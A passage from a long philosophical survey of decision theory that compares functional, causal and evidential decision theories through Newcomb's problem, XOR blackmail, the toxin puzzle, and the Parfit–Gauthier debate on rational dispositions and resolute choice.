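Yudkowsky also gives a version with higher stakes, in which the agent's daughter is dying, the transparent box holds a serum with a 20 percent chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95 percent chance. He expects the reader to care less about being reasonable here. But a two-boxer will care even more about taking the weaker serum too, in case the opaque box is empty. Yudkowsky says the essay is not a knockdown criticism of CDT.

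### Fair problems

Judging decision theories by whether they win requires deciding which losses count. One answer is to count only losses in fair problems, where payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, and not on which decision rule leads it to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares define fairness slightly more narrowly, requiring that the agent's beliefs be accurate and that the outcome depend only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They accept that no theory can do best everywhere, since a mind reader could always give a million dollars to people who follow EDT. They claim that FDT seems to do better than CDT and EDT across fair problems, and that they have found no intuitively fair problem in which it loses to a rival.

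In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) also wants to judge decision rules by their results, and he uses a similar condition called theory-extensionality. A problem meets it if the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. Greene also assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited capacity to think.

A demon who kills everyone who follows CDT fails both conditions. Greene compares this to a drug trial in which someone poisons all the patients who get the flu treatment and nobody else. The placebo group will do better, but that is no evidence against the treatment. Newcomb's predictor meets both conditions, because she responds to predicted one-boxing and would pay someone who one-boxed out of superstition. Greene therefore denies that she rewards irrationality. She rewards one-boxing, which may or may not be irrational.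 He thinks someone who judges rationality by the effects of single acts should accept that rational agents end up worse off in Newcomb's problem.

The two conditions differ on payments that depend on how the agent would behave in some other problem. Suppose a mind reader gives a million dollars to any agent who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, though the agent is not facing that problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call this unfair. Greene's condition, as he words it, seems to allow it, because the mind reader makes no reference to any decision theory. Followers of CDT would collect the million and followers of EDT and FDT would not, so whether CDT's advantage here counts as fair depends on how the condition is worded.

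Neither condition is precise. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who has a copy of Fiona, a follower of FDT, and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The payoffs depend only on acts, yet Fiona always loses and followers of other theories may not. They think Fiona should be compared with a follower of CDT who plays against his own copy, but they don't know how to find such a counterpart for every problem. Greene's word "essentially" raises the same difficulty. If the copy is going to press the left button, fining everyone who acts like Fiona has the same effect as fining everyone who presses the left button.

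In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz tests the theory with a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that having them would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He values his existence highly, even a miserable one. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Followers of FDT therefore have much worse lives in this case than followers of CDT.

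A defender of FDT could call the case unfair because the man's existence depends on what his father did. But then the prisoner's dilemma against a twin is also unfair, since each player's payoff depends partly on what the twin does, and Yudkowsky and Soares count that dilemma as a success for FDT.

Even a perfect definition of fairness would leave open when to start counting an agent's gains and losses. Schwarz imagines a man who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. Among people who have received the demand, followers of CDT pay and do far better than followers of FDT, who refuse. Followers of FDT do better overall only if one also counts the cases in which they receive no demand because blackmailers expect them to refuse.

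Preferences have to be held fixed too. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones get a year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Two selfish followers of CDT will serve five years each. But if each cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own, staying silent reduces the total from ten years to two when the other is silent, and makes no difference to it when the other confesses. They will then serve one year each, as two selfish followers of FDT would. Nobody could tell from the sentences alone whether the better result came from a different rule or from kinder preferences.

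### Whose expected payoff

Caspar Oesterheld has argued that there is no neutral score for comparing decision theories. When outcomes are uncertain, we have to score a choice by its expected payoff, which EDT and CDT calculate differently. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff under EDT's formula and two-boxing has the higher one under CDT's, so anyone who presents either result as the performance of the two options has already assumed one of the theories. Running the experiment would not settle the disagreement, because an evidentialist would sort the records by what people chose, while a causalist would sort them first by what was in the opaque box.

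The disagreement is easier to see in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail, taken from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter in only two cases, if there are no termites and the homeowner would pay, or if there are termites and the homeowner would not pay. The letter explains this rule. Should a homeowner who receives it pay?

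A follower of EDT pays, because paying is conclusive evidence that she has no termites. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, because paying will not get rid of termites. If one house in a hundred has them, the average losses are:

| | Everyone, with or without a letter | Only people who receive the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | $10,990 | $1,000 |
| Would refuse | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

People who would pay have termites as often as anyone else, but 99 in 100 of them also lose $1,000 to the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the predictor can reliably extract money from followers of EDT by sending them cleverly designed good news. The tickle defence doesn't help, because a follower of EDT will pay even if she knows her own mind perfectly. But she can reply that, among people in her position, those who pay are $999,000 better off than those who don't.

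Both columns are correct. Before the letter came, a follower of EDT would herself have preferred the first column, and she would have bound herself to refuse if she could. A follower of CDT who uses the first column against her faces a similar objection, because the average over everyone who enters Newcomb's problem favours one-boxing. FDT does best on this kind of average in both problems, which is much of its appeal. But using the average means judging agents ex ante, before they have the letter, whereas EDT and CDT are rules for choosing with the information one now has.

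### What counts as the same agent

Some critics also object to how FDT describes agents. FDT treats an agent as a decision procedure that may run in several places, so a player who faces her psychological twin can regard both choices as the output of one procedure. Cooperation then gives her three units instead of one in the game described earlier. The critics think this result follows from the description and gives no reason to accept that description.

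A "genetic decision theory" could treat everyone with the same genes as one agent. It would recommend that identical twins cooperate with each other, and if they always happened to choose alike, twins who followed it would do better than two followers of CDT. But nobody would conclude from this that a person is identical with her genes. If one twin followed the genetic theory and the other followed CDT, the first would cooperate and the second would defect.

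A defender of FDT can say that this last case shows what is wrong with the genetic theory, which expects two people to choose alike when they don't. FDT describes agents better because two runs of the same procedure give the same output. This is a good argument for FDT's description of agents, but it relies on accurate prediction, and the higher payoffs add nothing to it.

Accuracy does not settle the dispute with CDT either. A follower of CDT may be as sure as anyone that her twin will do what she does. Yudkowsky and Soares note about XOR blackmail that followers of CDT and FDT can have similar beliefs about the actual world and still disagree sharply about what would have happened if they had chosen otherwise. In the twin case, the follower of CDT keeps her twin's choice fixed when she imagines changing her own, while the follower of FDT changes both.

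### An offer that CDT should refuse

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers miss out on a large sum but don't lose money they already have. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, looked for a case in which followers of CDT do lose such money. They point out that someone can make any theory look bad by paying people for following a rival theory, but that these payments cannot make the first theory's followers hand over money when they are free to walk away. A voluntary loss would also matter more in practice, because other people would have a reason to set up the situation.

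A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, and both of them know this. Whichever box the buyer takes, it has a 25 percent chance of containing $3, so the buyer gets back an average of 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 and loses 25 cents. Followers of EDT avoid this loss by buying neither box.

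A follower of CDT evaluates each purchase using her probabilities for what the seller has already done. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of box 1 and a purchase of box 2. Box 1 holds money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. By her estimate, buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so she buys a box.

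These figures are right, but the seller does not need to be 75 percent accurate. If she is right with probability r, any prize between $2 and $1/(1 − r) works. A prize above $2 makes at least one box look worth buying, and a prize below the upper limit keeps the average amount in the purchased box under $1. At 60 percent accuracy, the prize can be anything between $2 and $2.50.

Once the buyer has paid, she agrees with the seller that her box is probably empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this to construct a sure loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A buyer who follows CDT expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays the 20 cents. She could have kept all her money by refusing on both days. A buyer who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if she knew that she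 would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the loss comes from her willingness to buy on Tuesday.

This second case matters for neutrality. The average loss of 25 cents is a conditional expectation, and a follower of CDT can object that she doesn't choose by conditional expectations. She cannot make that objection to the 20 cents, because she loses it whatever is in the boxes.

The buyer might deny that the seller could predict her. But people are predictable even when this puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly won 61 percent more games of rock-paper-scissors than it had lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. A computer program whose code the seller knows would be entirely predictable. Tossing a coin to choose a box would help, but CDT never strictly prefers the coin, and the seller could announce that she will empty both boxes if she sees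 the buyer toss a coin. The buyer might also say that CDT was never meant for such cases. That would be odd, because the problem is so similar to Newcomb's, which CDT's defenders have always claimed to get right.

She might instead say that it is normal for a person's earlier and later choices to conflict. A follower of CDT would pay to bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction, but will take both boxes afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this example, because the prediction comes between the two choices and ends her influence over the contents. No such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday. Their distinction also helps with Wells's case, in which Eva pays $2,000 to avoid seeing a light. Eva disagrees with a later self who would have new information, whereas the buyer learns nothing new between Monday and Tuesday.

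Schwarz gives a better reply in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He thinks Oesterheld and Conitzer have refuted only a version of CDT in which the buyer uses the probabilities she had before she deliberated. On the version he prefers, an option must have the highest expected utility at the time of choice, once the buyer has taken her own inclination into account. No option meets this requirement. The table shows each option's value by CDT's formula, assuming the seller's mistakes are divided equally between the other two predictions.

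| What the buyer expects to do | Buy box 1 | Buy box 2 | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | +$1.63 | $0 |
| Buy box 2 | +$1.63 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Buy nothing | +$1.63 | +$1.63 | $0 |

Whatever she expects to do, something else looks better. Schwarz concludes that she should remain undecided. If the seller cannot predict what she will finally choose, she has an even chance of picking a box with money in it, so she can expect a profit and has no reason to pay the 20 cents. She will then do better than a follower of EDT, who buys nothing.

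If the seller can foresee how the buyer's deliberation will end, the buyer has no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, though he could also understand the view that no option is either permitted or forbidden. He sees little wrong with the buyer paying 20 cents on Monday if she knows she will do something stupid on Tuesday.

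This reply shows that CDT need not recommend buying a box. But against a seller who can foresee everything, Schwarz's version gives no recommendation, and the judgement that buying nothing is better comes from outside the formula. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest instead that the buyer could consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Each box is probably empty under one of the sets, so she buys neither, and she can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Either way, the offer counts against a simple form of CDT but does not refute two-boxing.

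### Four senses of winning

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) doubt that success can guide the choice of a decision rule at all. They examine four possible meanings of a claim they often hear from colleagues in AI safety, that one can choose between CDT, EDT and theories like FDT by seeing which gets the most utility.

**Avoiding dominated strategies.** An agent should not follow a plan that she is certain is worse for her than another she could have followed. This principle underlies the case of the 20 cents. Clifton and DiGiovanni accept it but think it excludes very little. It requires that an agent's behaviour fit some set of probabilities and values, but leaves open which ones and how she should decide. She could even use a range of probabilities, work out which plans they permit, pick one for some further reason, and still never suffer a sure loss.

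The principle also needs an assumption about whose losses to add together. Brian Hedden defended the view in 2015 that a person at different times is in effect several decision-makers, and that the later ones have no duty to spare the earlier ones a loss. If we do add the losses together, the principle counts against EDT as well as CDT. In Wells's case, Eva pays a $2,000 fee and then takes the box for free. However the coin lands, she ends up $2,000 poorer than if she had skipped the fee and still taken the box for free.

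**Doing well in the long run.** Some learning methods are proven to approach the best possible results, given enough trials. An agent who can try several strategies and keep the most successful one has good reason to use such a method. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that they cannot directly observe the outcomes they care about most, such as whether an intervention on an advanced AI system prevents a catastrophe. Some mistakes are also permanent, so there may be no second trial.

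Past success is a reason to trust a method only if whatever made it work before is still at work now. Going with one's gut may work for judging people but not for picking stocks, and we know this because we have some idea of why it works in one case and not the other. If we justified that idea by its own good record, we would need a further reason to trust that record. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers and two-boxers don't even disagree about the record. Yudkowsky's predictor has been right in all 100 observed cases, and a two-boxer can expect the next prediction to be right too.

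**Giving the answers that seem right.** Someone who feels strongly that refusing to pay is the winning move in XOR blackmail may prefer CDT to EDT for that reason. Clifton and DiGiovanni, citing Oesterheld, deny that such a feeling is an objective measure of performance. If we judge acts by their consequences, we cannot conclude that a rule is good or bad merely because it recommends a certain act.

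They conclude that we also need principles we accept for reasons other than their results. One of their examples is Occam's razor, which gives less weight to more complicated hypotheses. They don't claim that such principles are objectively true, only that we can reflect on which ones we find most compelling.

Success may still be useful as a test, despite their argument. If we judge Monday and Tuesday together, requiring agents to avoid dominated strategies rules out the simple version of CDT that pays the 20 cents. But this requirement doesn't determine which of the remaining rules is right, although the slogan implied that success would settle that.

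### The case for judging by success

Greene offers the most plausible reason for judging decision rules by their results. False beliefs, bad luck and limited abilities can all keep a person from getting what she wants, but it would be strange if her rationality did too. Among people with the same goals, beliefs, luck and abilities, we should expect the most rational to do best. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument. Everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows the rule whose followers do best, so it would be odd if her parents had to hide the correct theory from her.

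Joyce's Rachel would be glad too, but she would still say that her daughter leaves $1,000 behind for no good reason. So Greene's thought is one of the principles that Clifton and DiGiovanni say we need, and he cannot prove it by pointing to the money. Most people still find it attractive, and two-boxers have to explain why rationality should be the exception.

The rival measures often agree about which rule to adopt before anyone has made a prediction. At that point, adopting a rule that one-boxes both causes the predictor to fill the box and is evidence that she will, so followers of CDT and EDT can both recommend it. Both would also adopt a rule of refusing to pay in XOR blackmail, and both would rather buy neither box than be someone who predictably buys one. Schwarz grants that it makes sense to ask which rule an engineer should give an agent meant to get the most utility over its lifetime.

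The agreement has limits. A smoker who follows CDT and doesn't yet know whether she has the lesion would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, while one who follows EDT might accept it if she took it as evidence that she was healthy. The engineer must also know which problems the agent will meet and how often. Schwarz notes that the engineer would be unwise to build an FDT agent for a world in which someone gives such agents only bad options. A fairness condition excludes that world, but there is still no obvious way to weigh blackmail problems against Newcomb problems, and Greene suspects that no decision theory does best in every problem that meets his conditions.

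## Judging acts, dispositions or decision rules

People who agree on the best rule to adopt can still disagree about whether to follow it when doing so later goes against their interests. Derek Parfit thought that a person could be right to acquire a disposition even if acting on it would be irrational. David Gauthier thought that if a disposition is the best one to have, acting on it is also rational. They argued mainly about threats and promises, but the same question comes up in Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer may well wish she had become a one-boxer before the predictor examined her.

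### Making oneself irrational

Parfit (1984) imagines that a robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who need at least fifteen minutes to arrive. The robber threatens to start shooting the man's children one by one unless the man opens the safe that holds his gold within five minutes. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family so nobody can describe his car to the police. If the man ignores the threat, the robber may kill one child to prove he means it.

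The man remembers reading *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling, and takes a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling around the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and asking him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries that it is agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, and he seems unlikely to write down the car's licence number, so the robber's best course is to leave.

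Parfit thinks any plausible theory of rationality will approve of taking the drug. But what the man does under its influence is still irrational, and he may hurt himself or his children before the police come. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". He uses the case to reject the principle that if it is rational to give oneself a motive and irrational to get rid of it, then it cannot be irrational to act on it. The man would be foolish to take an antidote while the robber is in the house, even though the drug is making him act irrationally.

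Parfit also has a less exotic example. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, although she believes that only happiness makes her life go better. On those days, she freely does what is irrational by her own standard. But if she cared less about her books, she would find her work boring and be less happy overall, so she thinks the desire is worth having despite the bad days.

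Parfit argues that these cases do not refute what he calls the Self-interest Theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. Many people would do worse if they never acted against their own interests, but Parfit says the theory gives each person only one aim, that his life go as well as possible, and being rational is not a further aim. Someone who would do better with another disposition should therefore acquire it if he can. If he could and doesn't, his losses are no objection to the theory, just as a doctor is not at fault when a patient refuses to move to a healthier climate and dies.

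Some two-boxers think it is rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition before the prediction but irrational to act on it, which would be another case of rational irrationality.

### Carrying out the best plan

Gauthier rejected this split between the disposition and the act. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he called a disposition rational if a person who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other, and he judged her choices by whether they express such a disposition. Greene restates the idea in terms of plans, saying that an agent should do what a plan requires if following it had the highest expected utility at some earlier time. Gauthier wanted to show that it can be rational to keep an agreement even when breaking it would leave the agent better off, because others offer better agreements to people who are disposed to keep them.

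Parfit tested this view with an example about threats. A woman and a man share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. The woman makes herself into someone who always carries out her threats. She has a bomb that could destroy the island, and she forces the man to work as her slave by threatening to use it. He can free himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since she would then gain nothing by threatening him. This is a good bet, so he does it. Then, in a lapse of memory, she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. He knows she will do it. If his disposition was the best one to acquire, Gauthier has to say that it is rational for him to keep the coconut and die.

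Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, but later revised his view. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, examines three versions of it, which differ in when the disposition has to look beneficial:

- It is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. The man on the island had such a belief, so he should refuse and die.
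- It is rational to act on a disposition if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Now the man can hand over the coconut, because the threat shows him that the change was a mistake. But suppose that ignoring threats had saved his life some time ago, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition was then good for him on the whole, so he should still refuse, and die with his rescuers in sight.
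- It is rational to act on a disposition if having it is making one's life go better now. The man can hand over the coconut in every version of the story. But a person who can break a promise quickly and secretly may do that too, because being trustworthy helped her when she was negotiating and is only a burden now.

The third version avoids the absurd deaths but gives up the conclusion Gauthier cared about most. He needs a version that requires people to keep their promises after the benefits have arrived without requiring them to make disastrous refusals, and Parfit doubts that one exists.

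Gauthier replied to the robbery case that the man's crazy behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber that threats won't work. Parfit responded by changing the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man then beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view these acts are rational, even though they have no effect on the robber, because they come from a disposition that the man is better off having.

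This is a serious objection to judging acts by the dispositions behind them. It has less force against the principle about plans, because burning the manuscripts was a side effect of the drug, not part of a plan. Parfit thinks the same is true of every act Gauthier wants to defend. In writing about nuclear deterrence, Gauthier argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis had claimed that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to retaliate. Parfit sides with Lewis because he thinks that, to succeed, such a policy needs only the intention or disposition, and that the acts are its unwelcome side effects.

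But an intention to retaliate is tied more closely to retaliating than the drug is to the burnt manuscripts. The man could have taken a drug with different side effects, whereas nobody can intend to retaliate without being prepared to do it. In 1983 Gregory Kavka published a puzzle about whether a person can have the useful intention while regarding the act as pointless.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an eccentric billionaire who shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will detect whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will arrive hours before she is due to drink it, and she is free to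 change her mind.

She signs at once, planning to collect the million and not drink the toxin. Then she realizes that if this is still her plan at midnight, she won't intend to drink it. She thinks she may have to drink it after all, since a million dollars is worth a day of illness. But by the afternoon the money will either be in the account or not, and drinking can't change that. Next she considers forming the intention tonight and changing her mind in the morning. But someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink.

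Her son suggests that she bind herself by signing an agreement to give everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink, or by hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's contract forbids this, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the relevant facts. The woman remembers Newcomb's problem and hopes to learn that the earlier winners were those who went on to drink, but she is the first person to receive the offer. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and keeps muttering that she will drink the toxin.

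Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control. If an intention were a command that one gives oneself, a person offered a million dollars to intend to drink a toxin could simply give the command at the required time. Kavka thinks that intentions are instead dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. The money gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but she has no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. People can't intend something just because they would be paid to, any more than they can believe something for that reason.

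Parfit's reasoning implies that it would be rational for the woman to turn herself into someone who would drink, even though drinking would still be irrational. The man in the robbery saved his family by taking a drug that made him irrational, but the contract forbids her from doing anything like that. If she believes that drinking would be irrational and knows that she will act rationally tomorrow, she can't form the intention to drink, so she gets nothing.

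Under Gauthier's principle, her best plan is to form the intention to drink the toxin and then drink it, which gets her a million dollars and a day of illness. Drinking is therefore rational, so she can expect to drink tomorrow without expecting to be irrational. Nothing then prevents her from forming the intention tonight, though she will still have to drink the toxin when the money is already in the bank.

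In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) replaced his earlier view with a more cautious one, on which drinking also seems rational. As MacIntosh (2022) summarises it, a person should not act on an intention, or even form it, if she expects that carrying it out would make her worse off than never having had it. A woman who has received the million and drinks the toxin is much better off than if she had never intended to drink it. But a country whose nuclear threat has failed would be worse off retaliating than if it had never made the threat. The revision lets Gauthier endorse keeping promises and reject disastrous threats. As Greene points out, it also gives up the benefits of threats that would have worked.

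Most philosophers who discuss the toxin puzzle side with Kavka. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent dissenters from the view that an ordinary person cannot win the prize. Mele (1996) criticises both in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects two arguments for the claim that drinking is rational because the intention was. One treats the intention as a promise to oneself, and the other is Gauthier's argument from self-interest.

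The toxin puzzle gives Gauthier only limited support, because the person who does best sincerely intends at midnight to drink the toxin, receives the million dollars, and then changes her mind. Gauthier's agent beats Kavka's only because both can foresee what they will do in the afternoon. Someone who predicts her own behavior badly could get the money without the illness. Newcomb's problem offers little or no opportunity to gain this way, because the predictor forecasts the choice itself, including any late change of mind.

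### Resolute choice

McClennen proposed a related theory in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A "resolute chooser" works out which plan is best, resolves to follow it, and later acts on the resolution even if another act has become more attractive. In the toxin puzzle, she resolves in the evening to drink the toxin, and the next day she drinks it because she resolved to. Her resolution is not binding, since she could still pour the toxin away.

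McClennen's theory specifies the earlier time from which to judge a plan, which Gauthier's principle does not. The choice of time matters in Newcomb's problem because, by CDT's formula, the best plan before the prediction is to take one box, and the best plan afterwards is to take both. Greene compares a resolution to an anchor that the agent drops when she recognises the best plan. She should later do whatever was best from that point of view.

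McClennen's theory of resolute choice does not help an agent who had no chance to make a resolution before the prediction. In the usual telling of Newcomb's problem, she first hears about the predictor when the boxes are already in front of her. The best plan she can make then is to take both boxes, so the theory recommends the same choice as CDT, and she will probably leave with $1,000. This weakness does not show in the toxin puzzle, because the billionaire explains his offer several hours before the scan. If he had scanned her brain the previous night and told her only in the morning, resolute choice would not have helped.

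The agent could have resolved years ago to take one box if she ever met such a predictor, but only if the possibility had occurred to her. Greene, citing Chrisoula Andreou, concludes that in general a rule based on the agent's actual commitments will sometimes do worse than one based on the commitments she would have made. Christopher Meacham and Greene both have theories of the second kind. In *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene recommends following the plan that would have had the highest expected value "at the beginning", whether or not the agent ever thought about it.

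### What the experiment varies

Gauthier and McClennen thought rationality should help people succeed, but neither explained in much detail how to measure success. Greene tries to do so in his later paper on success-first decision theories by treating decision problems as experiments.

Greene takes the idea from Schelling. Suppose two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they give the same answer. Standard game theory favours neither answer, and two players who choose at random will match half the time. Real players do much better because a large majority say "heads". Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game, "whatever its rationalization, is consequently a rational rule". Greene wants to treat decision theory in the same way, finding out what works first and looking for the foundations afterwards, much as a pharmaceutical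 scientist may learn that a medicine works before anyone knows why. Philosophers usually start from axioms instead and accept whatever results follow.

An experiment measures how a dependent variable changes when the experimenter changes an independent variable. Here the dependent variable is the payoff, valued by the agent's own standards. No one has to run a trial, because the description of the problem already determines the results.

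Most decision theorists think that what an agent should do depends on her beliefs, which may be false. This makes it difficult to judge her decision by her actual payoff. Nozick, for example, said that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor, but never that the predictor was reliable. If the predictor is a fraud, one-boxers might get nothing. Greene therefore describes the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the problem needs, imagines a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and works out the average payoff in that situation. He also assumes that agents can think without limit, and he leaves out problems that reward people for holding a particular decision theory. Some problems may be too unclear for this treatment, but he sees no reason to doubt the results in the others on that account.

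Greene locates the disagreement about Newcomb's problem in the next step, the choice of independent variable. He uses a variant that Gibbard and Harper had already discussed, in which both boxes are transparent. To make this definite, suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box if she expects that the agent, on seeing it there, would take only that box. The agent sees $1,000 in the other box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in this one, and can still take one box or both.

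| What the experiment varies | Classic problem | Transparent problem |
|---|---|---|
| The act, holding fixed everything the act does not cause | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| The act, letting the prediction vary with it | One box | Two boxes |
| The decision rule | One box | One box |

The first row describes the experiment that favors CDT. The boxes' contents stay the same whatever the agent does, so taking both boxes always gets her $1,000 more, whether or not she can see the contents.

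The second row suits EDT. In the classic problem, the experimenter compares everyone who took one box with everyone who took both, and the one-boxers are richer. In the transparent problem, the agent already knows what the boxes contain, so she learns nothing more about the money from her choice. Among people who see a full box, those who take both get $1,001,000 and those who take one get $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, and followers of both theories usually leave with $1,000. Someone who takes one box even when she can see the million can therefore raise the "Why aren't you rich?" objection against EDT.

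In the third row, the experimenter gives some agents a rule that takes one box and others a rule that takes both, before the predictor examines them. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, agents with the one-box rule see the million in 99 cases out of 100 and average about $990,000. Agents with the two-box rule see it in one case out of 100 and average $11,000. The averages are the same in the classic problem, because the predictor responds to the agent's rule whether or not the boxes are transparent.

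The third experiment is causal because adopting the rule causes the predictor to fill the box. Greene concludes that a person can think of expected utility in causal terms and still take one box. He thinks one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether to test acts or decision rules, and that the usual dispute between the two formulas is a distraction. He thinks this also explains why the two sides baffle each other. Arntzenius once called one-boxers in the transparent problem insane, and Greene comments that they will look insane to anyone who thinks only acts should be tested.

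Testing decision rules does not always lead to EDT's answer in problems with opaque boxes or their equivalents. In the smoking lesion problem, neither the choice to smoke nor the rule behind it affects who has the lesion, so an agent whose rule permits smoking gets the pleasure and the same risk of cancer as everyone else. She should smoke on either test. The two tests do seem to give different answers in an example of Ahmed's that has no boxes. Death has predicted whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo, and is waiting for him there. For a dollar, the man can decide by tossing a coin, which Death can't predict. Half the people who pay survive, and nearly everyone else dies, so the best rule is to pay. But going to Damascus after a toss seems to have the same effects as going there without one, except that it costs a dollar more, so Greene thinks it is much less clear that paying is the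 best act.

### Predictions made before the agent existed

A test of acts begins when the agent can act, and a test of decision rules begins when she can adopt a rule. Anything that happened earlier is outside the test, because the act or rule being tested could not have affected it.

Greene accepts an awkward consequence for cases where the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, perhaps by studying the agent's parents. People who take one box will still be far richer than people who take both, but their decision rules can't have influenced forecasts made before they were born. Greene says that comparing such agents no longer measures how well their decision rules work. It might measure the effects of whatever produced the agents, which he calls an "agent generator", but that is a different subject from how rationally they decide.

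This is a large concession. One-boxers usually think the date of the forecast is irrelevant so long as the forecast is accurate, and FDT was designed to ignore the date. On Greene's approach, the date matters a great deal. The best rule takes one box if the forecast was made last week, but if it was made before the agent was born, her rule can affect her winnings only through the thousand dollars, which seems to favour taking both. An agent who doesn't know when the predictor made the forecast would have to find out, or estimate the probabilities, before she could choose.

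It also brings Greene closer to the two-boxers than he may want to be. They don't credit the one-boxer's choice for her millions, because the money was already in the box when she chose. Greene says the same about her decision rule when the prediction was made before she was born. Both views exclude whatever was settled before a cutoff, which is the act for two-boxers and the adoption of the rule for Greene. He needs a reason for thinking that his cutoff is the right one.

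### The best rule and the right act

The main objection to Gauthier and Greene is that they answer the question of which rule would be best to have, when the question is which act is rational. Two-boxers already agree that an agent who expects to meet the predictor would do well to become a one-boxer, so that point is not in dispute. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a forum post that sets Parfit against Gauthier, quotes someone who changed his mind about Newcomb's problem when he realised that he had been asking which decision would pay best, when he should have asked which decision theory would. A two-boxer will say that he had only changed the question he was answering.

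Parfit's version of the objection targets Gauthier's original argument. Gauthier started from the Self-interest Theory, showed that people would do better if they stopped believing it and accepted his own view, and concluded that his view was correct. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with the reply that if the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two are incompatible. If the theory is false, nothing follows from its implication that we should believe Gauthier's view. Gauthier later argued for his view directly, but Parfit thinks that he still confused the benefits of a belief with evidence for it. A demon might reward everyone who believes that an act is rational only if the person doing it is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie, which would make the belief very useful even though it is false.

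Greene can avoid this reply. He excludes demons who reward people for their theories, and he doesn't argue that his account is true because believing it is beneficial. He proposes that a rational act just is one that the most successful rule recommends in the situation. But this assumes that a rule's success carries over to each act it recommends, which Parfit denies.

There are also reasons to doubt that the best plan always contains the best acts. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, an agent controls only what she does at the present choice point, so it is irrelevant what would happen if she chose differently at other times. A companion piece, *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*, describes a case in which the best plan and the best acts differ. The left door leads to a transparent box containing $7. The right door leads to two opaque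 boxes, one black and one white, and the agent may take one. A psychologist has worked out which of the two she would take, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other.

Suppose the agent has no idea which box she would take. By CDT's formula, going right and taking the black box is worth $5, and so is going right and taking the white box, because each box has an even chance of holding the money. The best plan is therefore to go left for $7. But if she went right, she would almost certainly get $10, because the psychologist would have filled whichever box she chose. Following the best plan costs her about $3, and she can see this before she opens a door. This is a problem only for people who judge plans by CDT's formula. For a follower of EDT, each plan to go right is worth about $10, so the best plan and the best act coincide.

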